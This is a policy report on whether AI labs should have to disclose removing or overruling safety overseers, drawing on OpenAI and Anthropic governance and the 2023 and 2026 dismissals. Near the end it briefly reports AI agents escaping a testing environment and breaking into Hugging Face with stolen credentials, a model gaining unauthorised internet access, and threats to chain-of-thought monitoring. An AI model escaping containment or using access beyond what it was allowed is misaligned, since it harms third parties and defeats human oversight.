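# Mandatory disclosure when safety overseers are removed or overruled at AI labs

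## Who oversees safety at AI labs and what would be reported

A mandatory disclosure rule would require AI labs, the companies that develop the most capable AI models, to report when they dismiss or overrule the people who check their decisions on safety grounds. It would borrow from a US rule for public companies that change auditors. Such a company must tell the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal securities regulator, within four business days. It must also report recent disagreements with the auditor and ask the auditor for a letter saying whether the company's account is correct. Whether a similar rule would work at an AI lab depends first on who the overseers are, who can dismiss them and what they can stop.

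### The overseers and their powers

A safety overseer is a person or body whose job includes checking or stopping a lab's decisions on safety grounds. Some are directors, board committees, or members of a trust outside the company, and many are ordinary employees. They differ most in who can dismiss them and whether they can stop a model's release or only advise against it.

| Overseer | Who appoints and dismisses | Power over a release |
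|---|---|---|
| Company directors | Stockholders, or a body with special voting rights | Can instruct or replace the chief executive |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | The board of the non-profit OpenAI Foundation, of which it is a committee | Can halt a release |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Existing trustees choose new ones, in consultation with Anthropic | None directly; elects and removes most directors |
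| Safety lead or internal advisory group | Management | Recommends |
| Safety team | Management | Tests and advises |

*Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) describes a typical start-up as one where investors take board seats along with their shares, and the board hires and fires senior managers. Directors have power over the chief executive but owe their seats to investors. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, have both departed from this pattern in different ways.

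OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee began as an advisory body. OpenAI created it in May 2024, weeks after effectively disbanding an internal safety team whose head had resigned, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Creates Oversight Board After Dissolving Safety Team* (2024). That September, chief executive Sam Altman left the committee and OpenAI gave it the power to delay launches, Fortune (2024) reported. The committee's current role dates from October 2025, when OpenAI turned its commercial business into a public benefit corporation (a company that must weigh a stated public purpose as well as stockholders' returns) controlled by the OpenAI Foundation. At the time, OpenAI signed a memorandum with California's attorney general. Under the memorandum, the committee can require changes to safety procedures and can halt a release, even of a model that meets the company's own safety thresholds,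 according to Stokel-Walker's *As Anthropic Goes Public* (2026).

The committee belongs to the Foundation's board, not the company's, but its remit covers all of OpenAI, according to the OpenAI Foundation. Zico Kolter, a machine-learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University, chairs it, and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano joined in September 2026. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal body below the committee, assesses each model's risks and recommends safeguards. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's published policy on severe risks, Altman or a designated alternative decides whether a model is safe enough to release. Altman can therefore release a model against the group's advice without breaking any rule, and the model will remain available unless the committee intervenes.

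Anthropic's main check is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body of up to five trustees with no financial stake in the company. The trust holds a special class of stock, Class T, which carries no economic rights but generally lets it elect and remove a majority of the directors, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its stock market listing. In practice, that majority is four of seven seats. The trust gained this power in stages. Under the original design, described in the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), it would elect one of five directors at first, then two, then three.

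The trust has the right to elect a majority of Anthropic's board, but a vacancy can leave it without one. In April 2026 the trust appointed Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of Novartis, and Anthropic announced that trust-appointed directors now made up most of the board. One of them, Jay Kreps, resigned in May, and the trust had not filled his seat by early October, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong. That left three trust-appointed directors and three others, and under Anthropic's charter the chief executive breaks a tie. The trust also had a vacancy among its own five seats. *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) listed four trustees that month: Neil Buddy Shah, the chair, Richard Fontaine, Ben Bernanke and Stubbs. The fifth, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, had left in August to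 become an Anthropic executive.

Accounts differ on whether the trust can stop a release. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal report, says the trust can block important decisions, under terms that Anthropic had not disclosed. In its prospectus, published four days later, Anthropic states that the trustees have no authority over day-to-day management or strategy (Popular AI, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, 2026). Both accounts could be true if the trust blocks decisions through its directors. As loops reads it, Anthropic's charter requires the company to notify the trust before certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else, and the trust's directors could then vote against the plan.

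The board can help with a release only if the release comes to it. *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters story carried by KSL, reports that Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee, whose members in October 2026 were Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. But Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had not seen an explicit mandate for management to defer to the board on such questions.

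Other labs have written down less. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the published safety policies of twelve AI companies against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score on risk governance, which includes board-level oversight, audit and internal challenge, was 20%. A company that matched the best of its peers on every governance criterion would have scored 75%. The median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was zero. Anthropic scored 75% on that criterion, G42, Cohere and Microsoft each scored 25% for mentioning a related role, and the other eight described no such role. Seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit. The researchers also found it unclear who has the final say or a veto over steps such as pausing development.

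These scores measure what companies have documented, and a lab may well have a risk officer whom its policy doesn't mention. But written policies matter a good deal for a reporting rule, because an outsider can hardly tell that a lab has overruled its overseer if no document identifies the overseer or the decisions that need that person's consent.

### When the checked party can replace the checker

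A weakness of all these arrangements, as with company auditors, is that the party under scrutiny often has a say in who scrutinises it.

Safety overseers who are employees have the weakest position. A safety lead works for the executives whose plans the lead may need to oppose, and those executives can dissolve the safety team. Board members have more protection, but they can also be forced out. In November 2023, OpenAI's directors dismissed CEO Sam Altman, but within days he was reinstated and most of the directors who had voted to dismiss him were leaving the board.

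OpenAI's present structure is meant to be sturdier, since the Foundation appoints and removes every director of the commercial company. However, many people sit on both boards, and Bret Taylor chairs both. Ellen Aprill, a tax law scholar at Loyola Law School, told Stokel-Walker that with so much overlap it is hard for directors "not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". OpenAI has partly addressed this concern by having Kolter sit only on the Foundation's board and Christiano attend the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer.

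Anthropic's trustees choose their own successors, but Anthropic says they do so in consultation with the company, and the founders helped select the first trustees. A single share of another special class gives the seven co-founders control of 50.1% of the votes on general stockholder matters, including elections to the seats that the trust does not fill. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reads the prospectus as allowing the founders and employees, acting together, to overrule the trust. An earlier charter, examined in AI Lab Watch's *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, already allowed large enough supermajorities of stockholders to change the trust without the trustees' consent. Any such change needs several groups to agree, so the trust is far harder to remove than a safety team, but the people it checks could still override it if they acted together.

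One remedy would be to take away labs' power to dismiss their safety overseers. Fan and Nguyen propose a partial step, in which corporate law would require AI start-ups to have a board-level safety committee, so that at least the committee's existence would not depend on the company's goodwill. A disclosure rule is more modest. It would let labs keep the power of dismissal but require them to disclose when they use it, in the hope that they will think harder before doing so or that outsiders will learn something when they do.

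### Removal, overruling and reasons

The two main ways a lab can get past an overseer's objection are removal and overruling. Removal means dismissing an overseer, forcing a resignation, declining to renew a term or dissolving an oversight body. Overruling means going ahead against an overseer's recorded objection but leaving the overseer in place. If OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group advised against releasing a model and Altman released it anyway, he would be overruling the group. Disbanding it afterward would count as removal.

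Whether removals or overrulings matter more depends on the overseer's powers. A lab has no need to remove an adviser, because it can decline the advice. But if a body with a veto, such as OpenAI's committee, halts a release, the company cannot lawfully override it, so anyone determined to proceed would have to change the committee's members or mandate. A disclosure rule that covered only removals would therefore miss most of what can happen to advisers, who are the most common kind of overseer, while one that covered only overrulings would miss the most likely way around a veto.

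Some ways of weakening an overseer count as neither removal nor overruling. A company could narrow a committee's mandate or stop sending it information, and a seat can stay empty for months, as the trust's fourth board seat did. An overruling also requires a recorded objection, so a lab could prevent a decision from counting as one by keeping its disagreements oral.

It is also easier to establish that an overseer was removed than why. Directors' names are public, so their removal is fairly easy to confirm, though the departure of a mid-level safety researcher may go unnoticed. The company and the overseer may honestly disagree about the reasons, a dismissal can have several at once, and a true statement can be too vague to be useful. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, it said he had not been "consistently candid" with the directors. A later independent review attributed the decision to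 a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about AI safety, and Stokel-Walker describes the dynamics as still contested three years on. In that case overseers dismissed an executive, but a lab's one-line explanation for dismissing an overseer would probably leave the reasons just as unclear.

### Five choices in any reporting rule

Anyone drafting a disclosure rule has to decide whether removals, overrulings and voluntary departures should each trigger a report. Cuéllar left the trust for a job at Anthropic and Kreps resigned from the board, and according to public accounts, neither was forced out. A rule limited to removals would not cover either departure. A rule covering every departure would include both, along with many uneventful ones, but regulators would not have to work out whether a resignation was really voluntary. The drafter also has to decide how far down the organisation the duty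 extends, from directors to individual members of a safety team.

The least demanding disclosure rule would require only a name, a post and a date. A fuller one would also require the company to explain why it acted. The auditor-change rule instead requires disclosure of recent disagreements, whether or not they led to the dismissal, so the company does not have to admit a motive and nobody has to prove one.

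The report could go to the public or to a regulator that keeps it confidential. Some labs already have a public channel. Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026, and listed companies must file a Form 8-K with the SEC soon after specified events. Labs without public investors don't have this channel. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who spent a year reviewing OpenAI's restructuring, could plausibly receive confidential reports. Outsiders currently see little of how labs govern themselves because, in Aprill's words, "they're not required to make very much public".

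Timing matters more for overrulings than for removals. Four business days is quick enough to report that someone has left, but it may be too slow for a decision to release a model over an objection, since millions of people could be using the model by then. A rule for such decisions might have to require advance notice, as Anthropic's charter already does for some of the company's dealings with its trust.

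Finally, the rule can either let the overseer respond to the company's report or leave that report as the only account. If the rule followed the precedent of the auditor's letter, a departing overseer would write a letter stating whether the report is correct, and the company would have to file the letter with the report. This is simple enough for a single director, but it is less clear who would write the letter for a safety team that no longer exists.

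Different combinations of these five choices lead to three broad policy options. Lawmakers could require labs to disclose publicly when an overseer is removed or overruled, and why. They could require labs to report the reasons confidentially to a regulator. Or they could add no rule and rely on labs' existing duties and on what overseers and journalists disclose on their own.

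## OpenAI's board in November 2023

The best-documented clash between an AI lab's chief executive and its overseers took place at OpenAI in November 2023. At the time, a single non-profit board governed the whole organisation, including its commercial arm. Three of the board's six members worked at OpenAI: chief executive Sam Altman; president Greg Brockman, who chaired the board; and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The other three were independent directors with no equity in the company: Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, a policy researcher at Georgetown University.

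### The dismissal and the return

Sutskever had been thinking about removing Altman for at least a year, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). He testified in October 2025 that removal had not seemed feasible until several directors had left and most of the board was no longer "obviously friendly" with Altman. The *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript* reproduces part of his testimony. He took his concerns to the three independent directors, who asked for supporting screenshots, and he sent them a 52-page memo. On the first page, he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of pitting executives against one another. He sent the memo as a disappearing email because he feared a leak, and he kept it from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to stop the discussions.

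Toner had co-authored a paper containing some criticism of OpenAI's safety practices, and Altman tried to remove her from the board shortly before it removed him, according to OODA Loop's *Former OpenAI board member calls for audits of top AI companies*, which cites Bloomberg. Sutskever testified that he had discussed her departure with Altman and had at one point supported it. He remembered the paper as praising Anthropic, a competitor, and thought it close to "obviously inappropriate" for a sitting director to publish.

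On Friday 17 November, the other four directors dismissed Altman, took him off the board and removed Brockman as chair. Altman learned of it on a video call, and the announcement went online right after the call, as he recalled in a post quoted in TheZvi's *OpenAI #10*. The announcement's one-sentence explanation was that, after "a deliberative review process", the board had concluded that Altman was "not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which hindered it in carrying out its responsibilities (OpenAI, 2023). The announcement gave no examples.

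Brockman quit the same day. SiliconANGLE (2023) reported that three senior researchers did too, including Aleksander Madry, who led a team that evaluated risks from AI. According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), McCauley later testified that the directors heard reports of Altman and Brockman phoning employees to say "There's been an evil coup". Fortune's *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board* (2024) reports that Microsoft had invested $13 billion in OpenAI and that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, openly backed Altman. More than 90% of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave.

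The directors also met OpenAI's executives, who argued that losing Altman would destroy the company and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. Sutskever recalled Toner replying that destroying the company would be consistent with the mission. That weekend the directors held a call with Anthropic's leaders about merging the two companies under Anthropic's leadership. Sutskever opposed the idea and remembered Toner as its strongest supporter. He didn't know which side had proposed it. The talks soon ended because of practical obstacles that Anthropic raised.

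By then the board was losing its allies. Sutskever signed the staff letter calling for Altman's return, and so did Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Murati had brought complaints about Altman's management to the board, which had just made her interim chief executive. She was the first to sign, according to *因“缺乏信任”被罢免的CEO，如何重返董事会？* (2026), a retelling of Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI* in the Chinese business magazine 中国企业家杂志.

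On 21 November the board agreed to rehire Altman. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, while D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, became chair. Sutskever confirmed under questioning that the board had agreed to resign, but the business school IMD described the three as having "been removed". Given the pressure on them, their resignation looks much more forced than voluntary.

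### What became public, and when

A special committee of the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale on 8 December 2023 to review the dismissal. The lawyers conducted dozens of interviews and examined more than 30,000 documents. On 8 March 2024, OpenAI published a six-paragraph summary of their findings and announced that Altman would rejoin the board.

WilmerHale traced the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, or OpenAI's finances. It found that the directors had acted on a shortened timetable, without warning key stakeholders, holding a full inquiry or letting Altman respond to their concerns. It also found that they had acted within their broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". Taylor told reporters that the review also found the earlier board had acted in good faith, according to OODA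 Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024). The summary did not describe any of the conduct that had led the directors to lose trust in Altman.

Toner gave examples on 28 May 2024 in an interview on the podcast The TED AI Show. She said that OpenAI had announced ChatGPT in 2022 without warning its board, and that Altman had not told the directors he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund (Fortune, 2024). She also said he had given them inaccurate information about the company's formal safety processes "on multiple occasions". According to the AI newsletter Transformer, she added that executives had come to the board with accusations of "psychological abuse". Two days before the interview, she and McCauley had written in The Economist that they stood by the dismissal and no longer believed AI companies could reliably govern themselves under the pressure of profit.

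Taylor and Larry Summers, another new director, replied in The Economist on 30 May. They denied the allegations and cited the WilmerHale review, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI board refutes allegations against CEO Sam Altman by former board members*. They also called Altman "highly forthcoming", according to Business Insider's *OpenAI board members brush off warning from ex-directors and defend Sam Altman* (2024). The new board agreed with the former members that AI requires effective regulation, according to The Star's *OpenAI responds to warnings of self governance by former board members* (2024).

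Much of the remaining detail came out because Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder, sued over its turn from a non-profit to a commercial business. A magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to hand over documents about the dismissal, according to MLex's *US judge orders OpenAI to provide documents about Altman's firing* (2025). Sutskever was then deposed in October 2025, and the contents of his deposition were public by 2 November, when *Ilya’s 10-Hour Deposition in Musk v. OpenAI Lawsuit Reveals Explosive New Details* (Chelsea_Sun, 2025) summarised them.

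The case went to trial in spring 2026. In recorded testimony, Murati described Altman as "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person" (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust*, 2026). Toner testified that the directors had acted on a pattern of behaviour concerning Altman's honesty and "his resistance of board oversight", and that there was "no single cause" (Fortune, 2026).

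The table below shows when a named participant or an official document put each fact on the public record. Newspapers had reported some of these facts earlier. The delay is the time since the dismissal on 17 November 2023.

| Fact | On the record | How | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| The board considered Altman "not consistently candid" | 17 November 2023 | Board's announcement | None |
| WilmerHale blamed a breakdown in trust, not product safety | 8 March 2024 | OpenAI's summary | 16 weeks |
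| The board held no full inquiry and did not let Altman respond | 8 March 2024 | OpenAI's summary | 16 weeks |
| Toner and McCauley stood by the dismissal and accused Altman of working against oversight | 26 May 2024 | Article in The Economist | 6 months |
| Toner's examples: ChatGPT, the Startup Fund, safety processes | 28 May 2024 | Podcast | 6 months |
| Sutskever had discussed Toner's removal with Altman | By 2 November 2025 | Deposition | Almost 2 years |
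| Sutskever's memo rested largely on material from Murati | By 2 November 2025 | Deposition | Almost 2 years |
| The directors discussed a merger with Anthropic | By 2 November 2025 | Deposition | Almost 2 years |
| Murati's sworn account of Altman's conduct | 6 May 2026 | Trial | Almost 2½ years |

The last four rows depended on a lawsuit about something else, without which the sworn accounts might never have appeared. Even the lawsuit did not test the WilmerHale review. Musk's lawyers objected that OpenAI had selectively disclosed its lawyers' confidential work. *Pretrial Order No. 2* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) barred defence witnesses from testifying that a prominent law firm had conducted an independent investigation on which OpenAI relied. The judge wrote that allowing this testimony would require "a mini-trial on the investigation itself".

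An advisory jury sided with OpenAI, and the judge adopted its verdict and dismissed Musk's claims, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) dates the decision to 18 May. The verdict left open whether the directors had good grounds to dismiss Altman in 2023, which the court did not need to decide because Musk's claims concerned OpenAI's charitable commitments.

### Two readings of the same events

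On one reading, OpenAI's overseers lost their seats for doing their job. Toner and McCauley described that job as providing "independent oversight" and protecting the company's public-interest mission. Directors who meet only periodically depend heavily on what the chief executive tells them. If Altman misled them about safety processes, they couldn't know whether those processes worked, and dismissing him was a reasonable response. Two of OpenAI's most senior executives have testified in support of the complaint about his honesty. On this view, the people who reversed the decision had the most to lose from it. They included an investor with $13 billion at stake and employees who held equity. Sutskever, one of those employees, testified that he had not been worried about losing his equity.

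On the other reading, the board acted badly and lost the confidence of the people it governed. Sutskever himself called the process "rushed" and blamed the directors' inexperience. His testimony also weakens the memo considerably. Most or all of its screenshots came from Murati, so his evidence is not independent of hers. He had not spoken to several of the people whose experiences the memo described, because it "didn't occur" to him.

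One section accused Altman of lying to Murati about what Jason Kwon, another executive, thought of the Deployment Safety Board, which reviewed new models. Sutskever had not asked Kwon. He testified that he didn't know whether the model in question, GPT-4 Turbo, had gone through the review, and that in hindsight he hadn't known whether Altman wanted it to. He said he had learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge for matters like this".

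The directors also misjudged the staff. Sutskever had expected employees not to "feel strongly either way". Madry's reported resignation makes it hard to describe the dispute as one between safety staff and commercial staff. The merger talks also count against the board, because within about two days of dismissing the chief executive, the directors were considering handing the company to a rival.

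The two readings are largely compatible, because a board can have good reasons for a decision and still carry it out badly. The evidence of poor process is strong, and comes from both WilmerHale and the director who had pressed for the dismissal. The evidence about Altman's honesty is weaker but still substantial, and the new board's defence does little to rebut it. Taylor and Summers became directors after the dismissal, so their dealings with Altman can't show what he told their predecessors. WilmerHale's finding that his conduct "did not mandate removal" is also consistent with the view that it justified removal, since the firm accepted that the board had discretion.

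The parties' accounts of safety can be reconciled. WilmerHale found that concerns about product safety did not cause the dismissal. Toner complained that the board couldn't rely on what Altman told it about safety processes. Directors can have that concern without believing that any particular product is dangerous. For an overseer, unreliable information may be a more serious problem than a dangerous product.

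### A reason too vague to test

WilmerHale concluded that the board's announcement had accurately recounted its decision and reasons. Yet the announcement's phrase "not consistently candid" could describe a chief executive who hid safety problems, one who failed to disclose a financial interest, or one who told feuding colleagues what each wanted to hear. These would call for quite different responses, and readers could not tell from the announcement which had happened. Nor could they check its reference to "a deliberative review process", which is hard to reconcile with the later finding that the board had held no full inquiry.

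Employees and investors chose sides within four days, when the board's official explanation was still a single sentence. Toner gave her examples six months later, after the new board had endorsed Altman's return and closed its review. Fortune observed after her interview that the lack of clear reasoning had made Altman look like the victim of "clumsy amateurs".

The directors may have had reasons to say little. Much of their evidence came from Murati, and detailed examples could have exposed her as a source just as she took over as interim chief executive. A fuller explanation would have helped outsiders judge the decision, but it might not have changed the result. Murati and Sutskever knew the evidence better than almost anyone, and both signed the letter asking for Altman back.

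OpenAI's summary of the review gives no reason for the departure of Toner, McCauley and Sutskever, which is the event that a rule on removing overseers would cover.

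## Safety staff dismissed and safety teams dissolved

Labs often do not announce it when they dismiss a safety researcher, lose one to a resignation, or dissolve a safety team but keep its members employed. By contrast, OpenAI could not have replaced most of its board in 2023 unnoticed. A reporting rule would count dismissals and dissolved teams as removals, but not most resignations.

### Departures from OpenAI in 2024

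OpenAI set up its Superalignment team in July 2023 to work out how people could control AI systems more capable than themselves, and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. Sutskever led the team with Jan Leike, a longtime safety researcher. Both left in May 2024 and OpenAI disbanded the team that month, according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*. To explain his departure, Leike wrote publicly that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about priorities for some time, and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported that the team never received the computing power OpenAI had promised, which supports his last complaint.

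Leike described a long disagreement over priorities. He didn't cite a specific decision that OpenAI made over his objection, so his case was probably not an overruling in the sense used here, though he clearly felt he had lost the argument.

Other resignations that year were less clearly the result of conflict. John Schulman, a co-founder who led alignment work after Leike, left for Anthropic in August and wrote that he had not lacked support for his research. Lilian Weng, another safety lead, left in November. Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI on its readiness for artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at most intellectual work), resigned in October. He partly blamed limits on what he could publish, and wrote that "neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab is ready". OpenAI disbanded his AGI Readiness team and moved its members to other departments. The Safety and Security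 Committee had originally included five technical and security staff alongside the directors. Obsolete reported that by April 2025, only two of the five still had the same or similar jobs at OpenAI.

OpenAI also dismissed a member of the Superalignment team, Leopold Aschenbrenner, in April 2024. He had written a memo about protecting the company's models and research secrets from espionage, especially by the Chinese Communist Party, and shared it with the board after a serious security incident. According to thezvi's *OpenAI #8*, he said human resources gave him a formal warning for sharing the memo. He also said the company questioned him before dismissing him about his views on safety, his team's loyalty and what he had done during the board crisis.

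OpenAI told Aschenbrenner that it was dismissing him over a leak. He said the supposed leak was a set of safety planning notes he had sent to three outside researchers for comment after removing anything sensitive. OpenAI said the security concerns he had raised did not lead to his departure. Thezvi concluded that the company was treating almost any expression of concern as disloyalty. That conclusion is stronger than the evidence supports, since it relies on Aschenbrenner's account alone, but the dispute resembles the one that followed the dismissals of October 2026.

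For years, people who left OpenAI had a strong financial reason to stay silent. In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that the company's exit agreements barred departing employees from ever criticising it or mentioning the ban. Anyone who refused to sign risked losing equity they had already earned, which for some was worth millions of dollars. Altman said he hadn't known about the threat to equity and was embarrassed by it. Within days OpenAI told former employees that it would not enforce the terms.

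The exit agreements make safety researchers' departures from OpenAI before mid-2024 hard to interpret. A researcher who left quietly may have had no dispute with the company, or may have signed an agreement not to criticize it. The same problem would arise with a departing overseer's response letter. If an exit agreement can forbid criticism, readers will learn very little from a mild letter or the absence of one.

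### The Preparedness team

OpenAI created the Preparedness team in late 2023 to track catastrophic risks from its most advanced models and design ways to contain them. These risks included cyberattacks, persuasion, models acting autonomously, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI used the team's findings in deciding whether a model was safe to release, so the team was closer to an oversight body than Superalignment, which mainly did research.

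The team's first head was Aleksander Madry, one of the researchers who had reportedly quit during the board crisis. In July 2024 OpenAI moved him to work on AI reasoning without announcing the change. A former senior employee told Obsolete that Madry had at one point been the only person in a safety role "who was empowered at all". His successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, left the post in spring 2025 and disclosed this himself weeks later, in a LinkedIn post saying that he was now an intern on a healthcare team. Nothing suggests that OpenAI pushed him out. A spokesperson then said that the company had put all safety governance under the Safety Advisory Group and had spread preparedness work across several teams.

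On 17 August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), senior staff in existing teams had taken over its duties, with one person responsible for biological risk and another for cyber risk, and nobody appeared to have lost a job. OpenAI reportedly described the change as streamlining before a stock market listing.

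OpenAI denied the report the next day, but the Financial Times did not withdraw its story. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson told Constantin. The spokesperson said the research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. OpenAI had not previously named the executive in charge of this work.

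The two accounts describe much the same arrangement and differ mostly on whether to call it a team. OpenAI may have lost a single group that looked at all the risks together, which Constantin considered the main change. This could matter for a model whose abilities each look tolerable alone but are dangerous in combination. But the Safety Advisory Group still assesses each model as a whole, and all the specialists report to one person, so the loss is probably smaller than "disbanded" suggests. It is hard to be sure from outside, and OpenAI did not name the advisory group's members when it updated its published policy in April 2025.

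The timing drew attention because, weeks earlier, a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents had escaped from a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents were looking for information they needed for a task. OpenAI may have reorganised its risk work as a reasonable response to this failure, or it may have broken up a team that had become inconvenient. Neither the Financial Times report nor OpenAI's reply gives enough detail to tell which. Some of the change may also have predated the incident by more than a year, since OpenAI had already said in 2025 that several teams shared the work.

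### The dismissals of October 2026

After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI asked METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, to investigate independently. METR published a detailed report in late August. On 12 September, Altman publicly promised to give independent evaluators continuing access to OpenAI, similar to an employee's. On 1 October, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety staff: Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the investigation, and Balesni had also worked on it.

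OpenAI said that day that its investigation had confirmed that the three "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". It also said it had found a pattern of misconduct, according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*.

Korbak, Wang and Balesni replied on 8 October with a four-page open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, addressed to the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and another internal body, the Mission Advisory Council. They argued that the dismissals were directly relevant to these bodies' oversight of safety. They wrote that they had acted within the norms of the time and that their abrupt departure was making former colleagues afraid to speak. Each also posted a short statement on social media.

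The three cases differ considerably. The table sets out the reasons that the researchers say OpenAI gave them, alongside their replies.

| Researcher | Work at OpenAI | Reason given, by the researcher's account | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak | Research on monitoring models' reasoning; contact for METR | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and he tried to follow policies that were still changing |
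| Wang | Co-led work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe | She accessed an executive's email | She had been given access for recruiting, had asked for its removal, and reported opening a sensitive email within minutes |
| Balesni | Tests of models' alignment; joint work with other companies on monitoring | None stated in the letter | He kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details before sharing material |

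OpenAI answered the letter the next morning, repeating that the three researchers had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*). It called their conduct a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). Balesni had written that OpenAI dismissed them for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

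These positions are partly compatible. Korbak's job may have included talking to METR, but he may still have shared something that OpenAI's rules did not allow. OpenAI may also have found a real breach of policy and punished it more harshly because the information went to an outside evaluator. The dispute depends on what the policies permitted at the time. Korbak and colleagues wrote that the investigation had no precedent and that OpenAI was developing its internal policies "in real time". If so, it is hard to see how those policies could also have been "clear", unless OpenAI meant an older, more general rule on confidential information.

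The researchers also chose their words carefully. They flatly denied leaking information to the press, but on their dealings with outside organisations they wrote only that they did not "believe" they had exceeded the mandates of their jobs, and that Korbak had made "every effort" to follow the policies as they stood. This wording allows for an honest mistake about where the limits were.

Wang's case fits the researchers' larger argument least well, because opening an executive's email is an ordinary security problem with no obvious link to outside evaluators. But her explanation is specific enough for OpenAI to check, since its IT department should have a record of her requests to remove the access and the executive would know whether she reported the mistake. If her account is right, dismissal looks severe. OpenAI has not publicly said whether it accepts it.

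A wider dispute concerned how well OpenAI can monitor its models. Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, and safety staff can read this "chain of thought" for signs of deception or other trouble. Such monitoring becomes less useful if a model reasons in ways that people cannot follow. Korbak had helped to trace why it worked less well on OpenAI's Astra models, while Balesni was trying to get several companies to commit to preserving it. On 1 September The Information published an article about concerns over a secret technique behind Astra. Korbak and colleagues denied being the source and said the article had harmed their efforts to get companies to agree. OpenAI did not publicly accuse them of that leak.

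OpenAI also didn't publicly connect the dismissals to METR or Hugging Face, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026). Korbak said OpenAI gave him the METR reason orally but never in writing. He was called into a meeting with the head of safety, who told him the company no longer trusted him, and a security guard then walked him out. The head of safety's role complicates any account in which commercial managers got rid of safety staff. If that person was Jain, whom OpenAI had named head of safety in August, one safety overseer took part in removing others. The meeting doesn't establish who made the decision or why.

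Several facts that would help resolve the dispute remain private. OpenAI has not said which policies the researchers broke, what information they shared and with whom, or whether its Safety and Security Committee knew of the dismissals beforehand. Nor has it explained why it described three different sets of conduct as a pattern. The researchers' letter does not include their messages to METR or to other companies, the policies they believed they were following, or any evidence for their claim that board members and senior executives supported Balesni. They also wrote that they were rumoured within OpenAI to have shared a memo meant for the board, and that nobody had put this allegation to them.

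OpenAI and the researchers may both have good reasons for keeping some of this private. Publishing the messages could expose the information OpenAI wants to protect, and the researchers could face legal claims if they released them. But outsiders have only the company's general assertion and the necessarily partial defence of the people it dismissed. Huo (2026), in *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, set out the same opposing claims but found no document that would show which is right.

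In their letter, Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to keep its promise on outside evaluators, avoid making its models harder to monitor, and write down how employees may work with external safety organisations. They feared that the company would use their dismissal as a pretext for giving METR less access. Wang warned colleagues that anyone who worked closely with outside safety groups "could be next, without being told why". This effect on remaining staff could matter more than the loss of three jobs. It could occur even if OpenAI had sound grounds for all three dismissals, because employees who don't know the grounds cannot tell which conduct to avoid.

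Twenty Democratic members of the House of Representatives took up the case at the end of October. They wrote to Altman asking him to protect whistleblowers at OpenAI and to keep a pause on its models in place until there was independent oversight, according to *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models on 20 September, after a research model gained limited internet access, and had resumed on 1 October. If this was the pause the members meant, it had ended a month before their letter.

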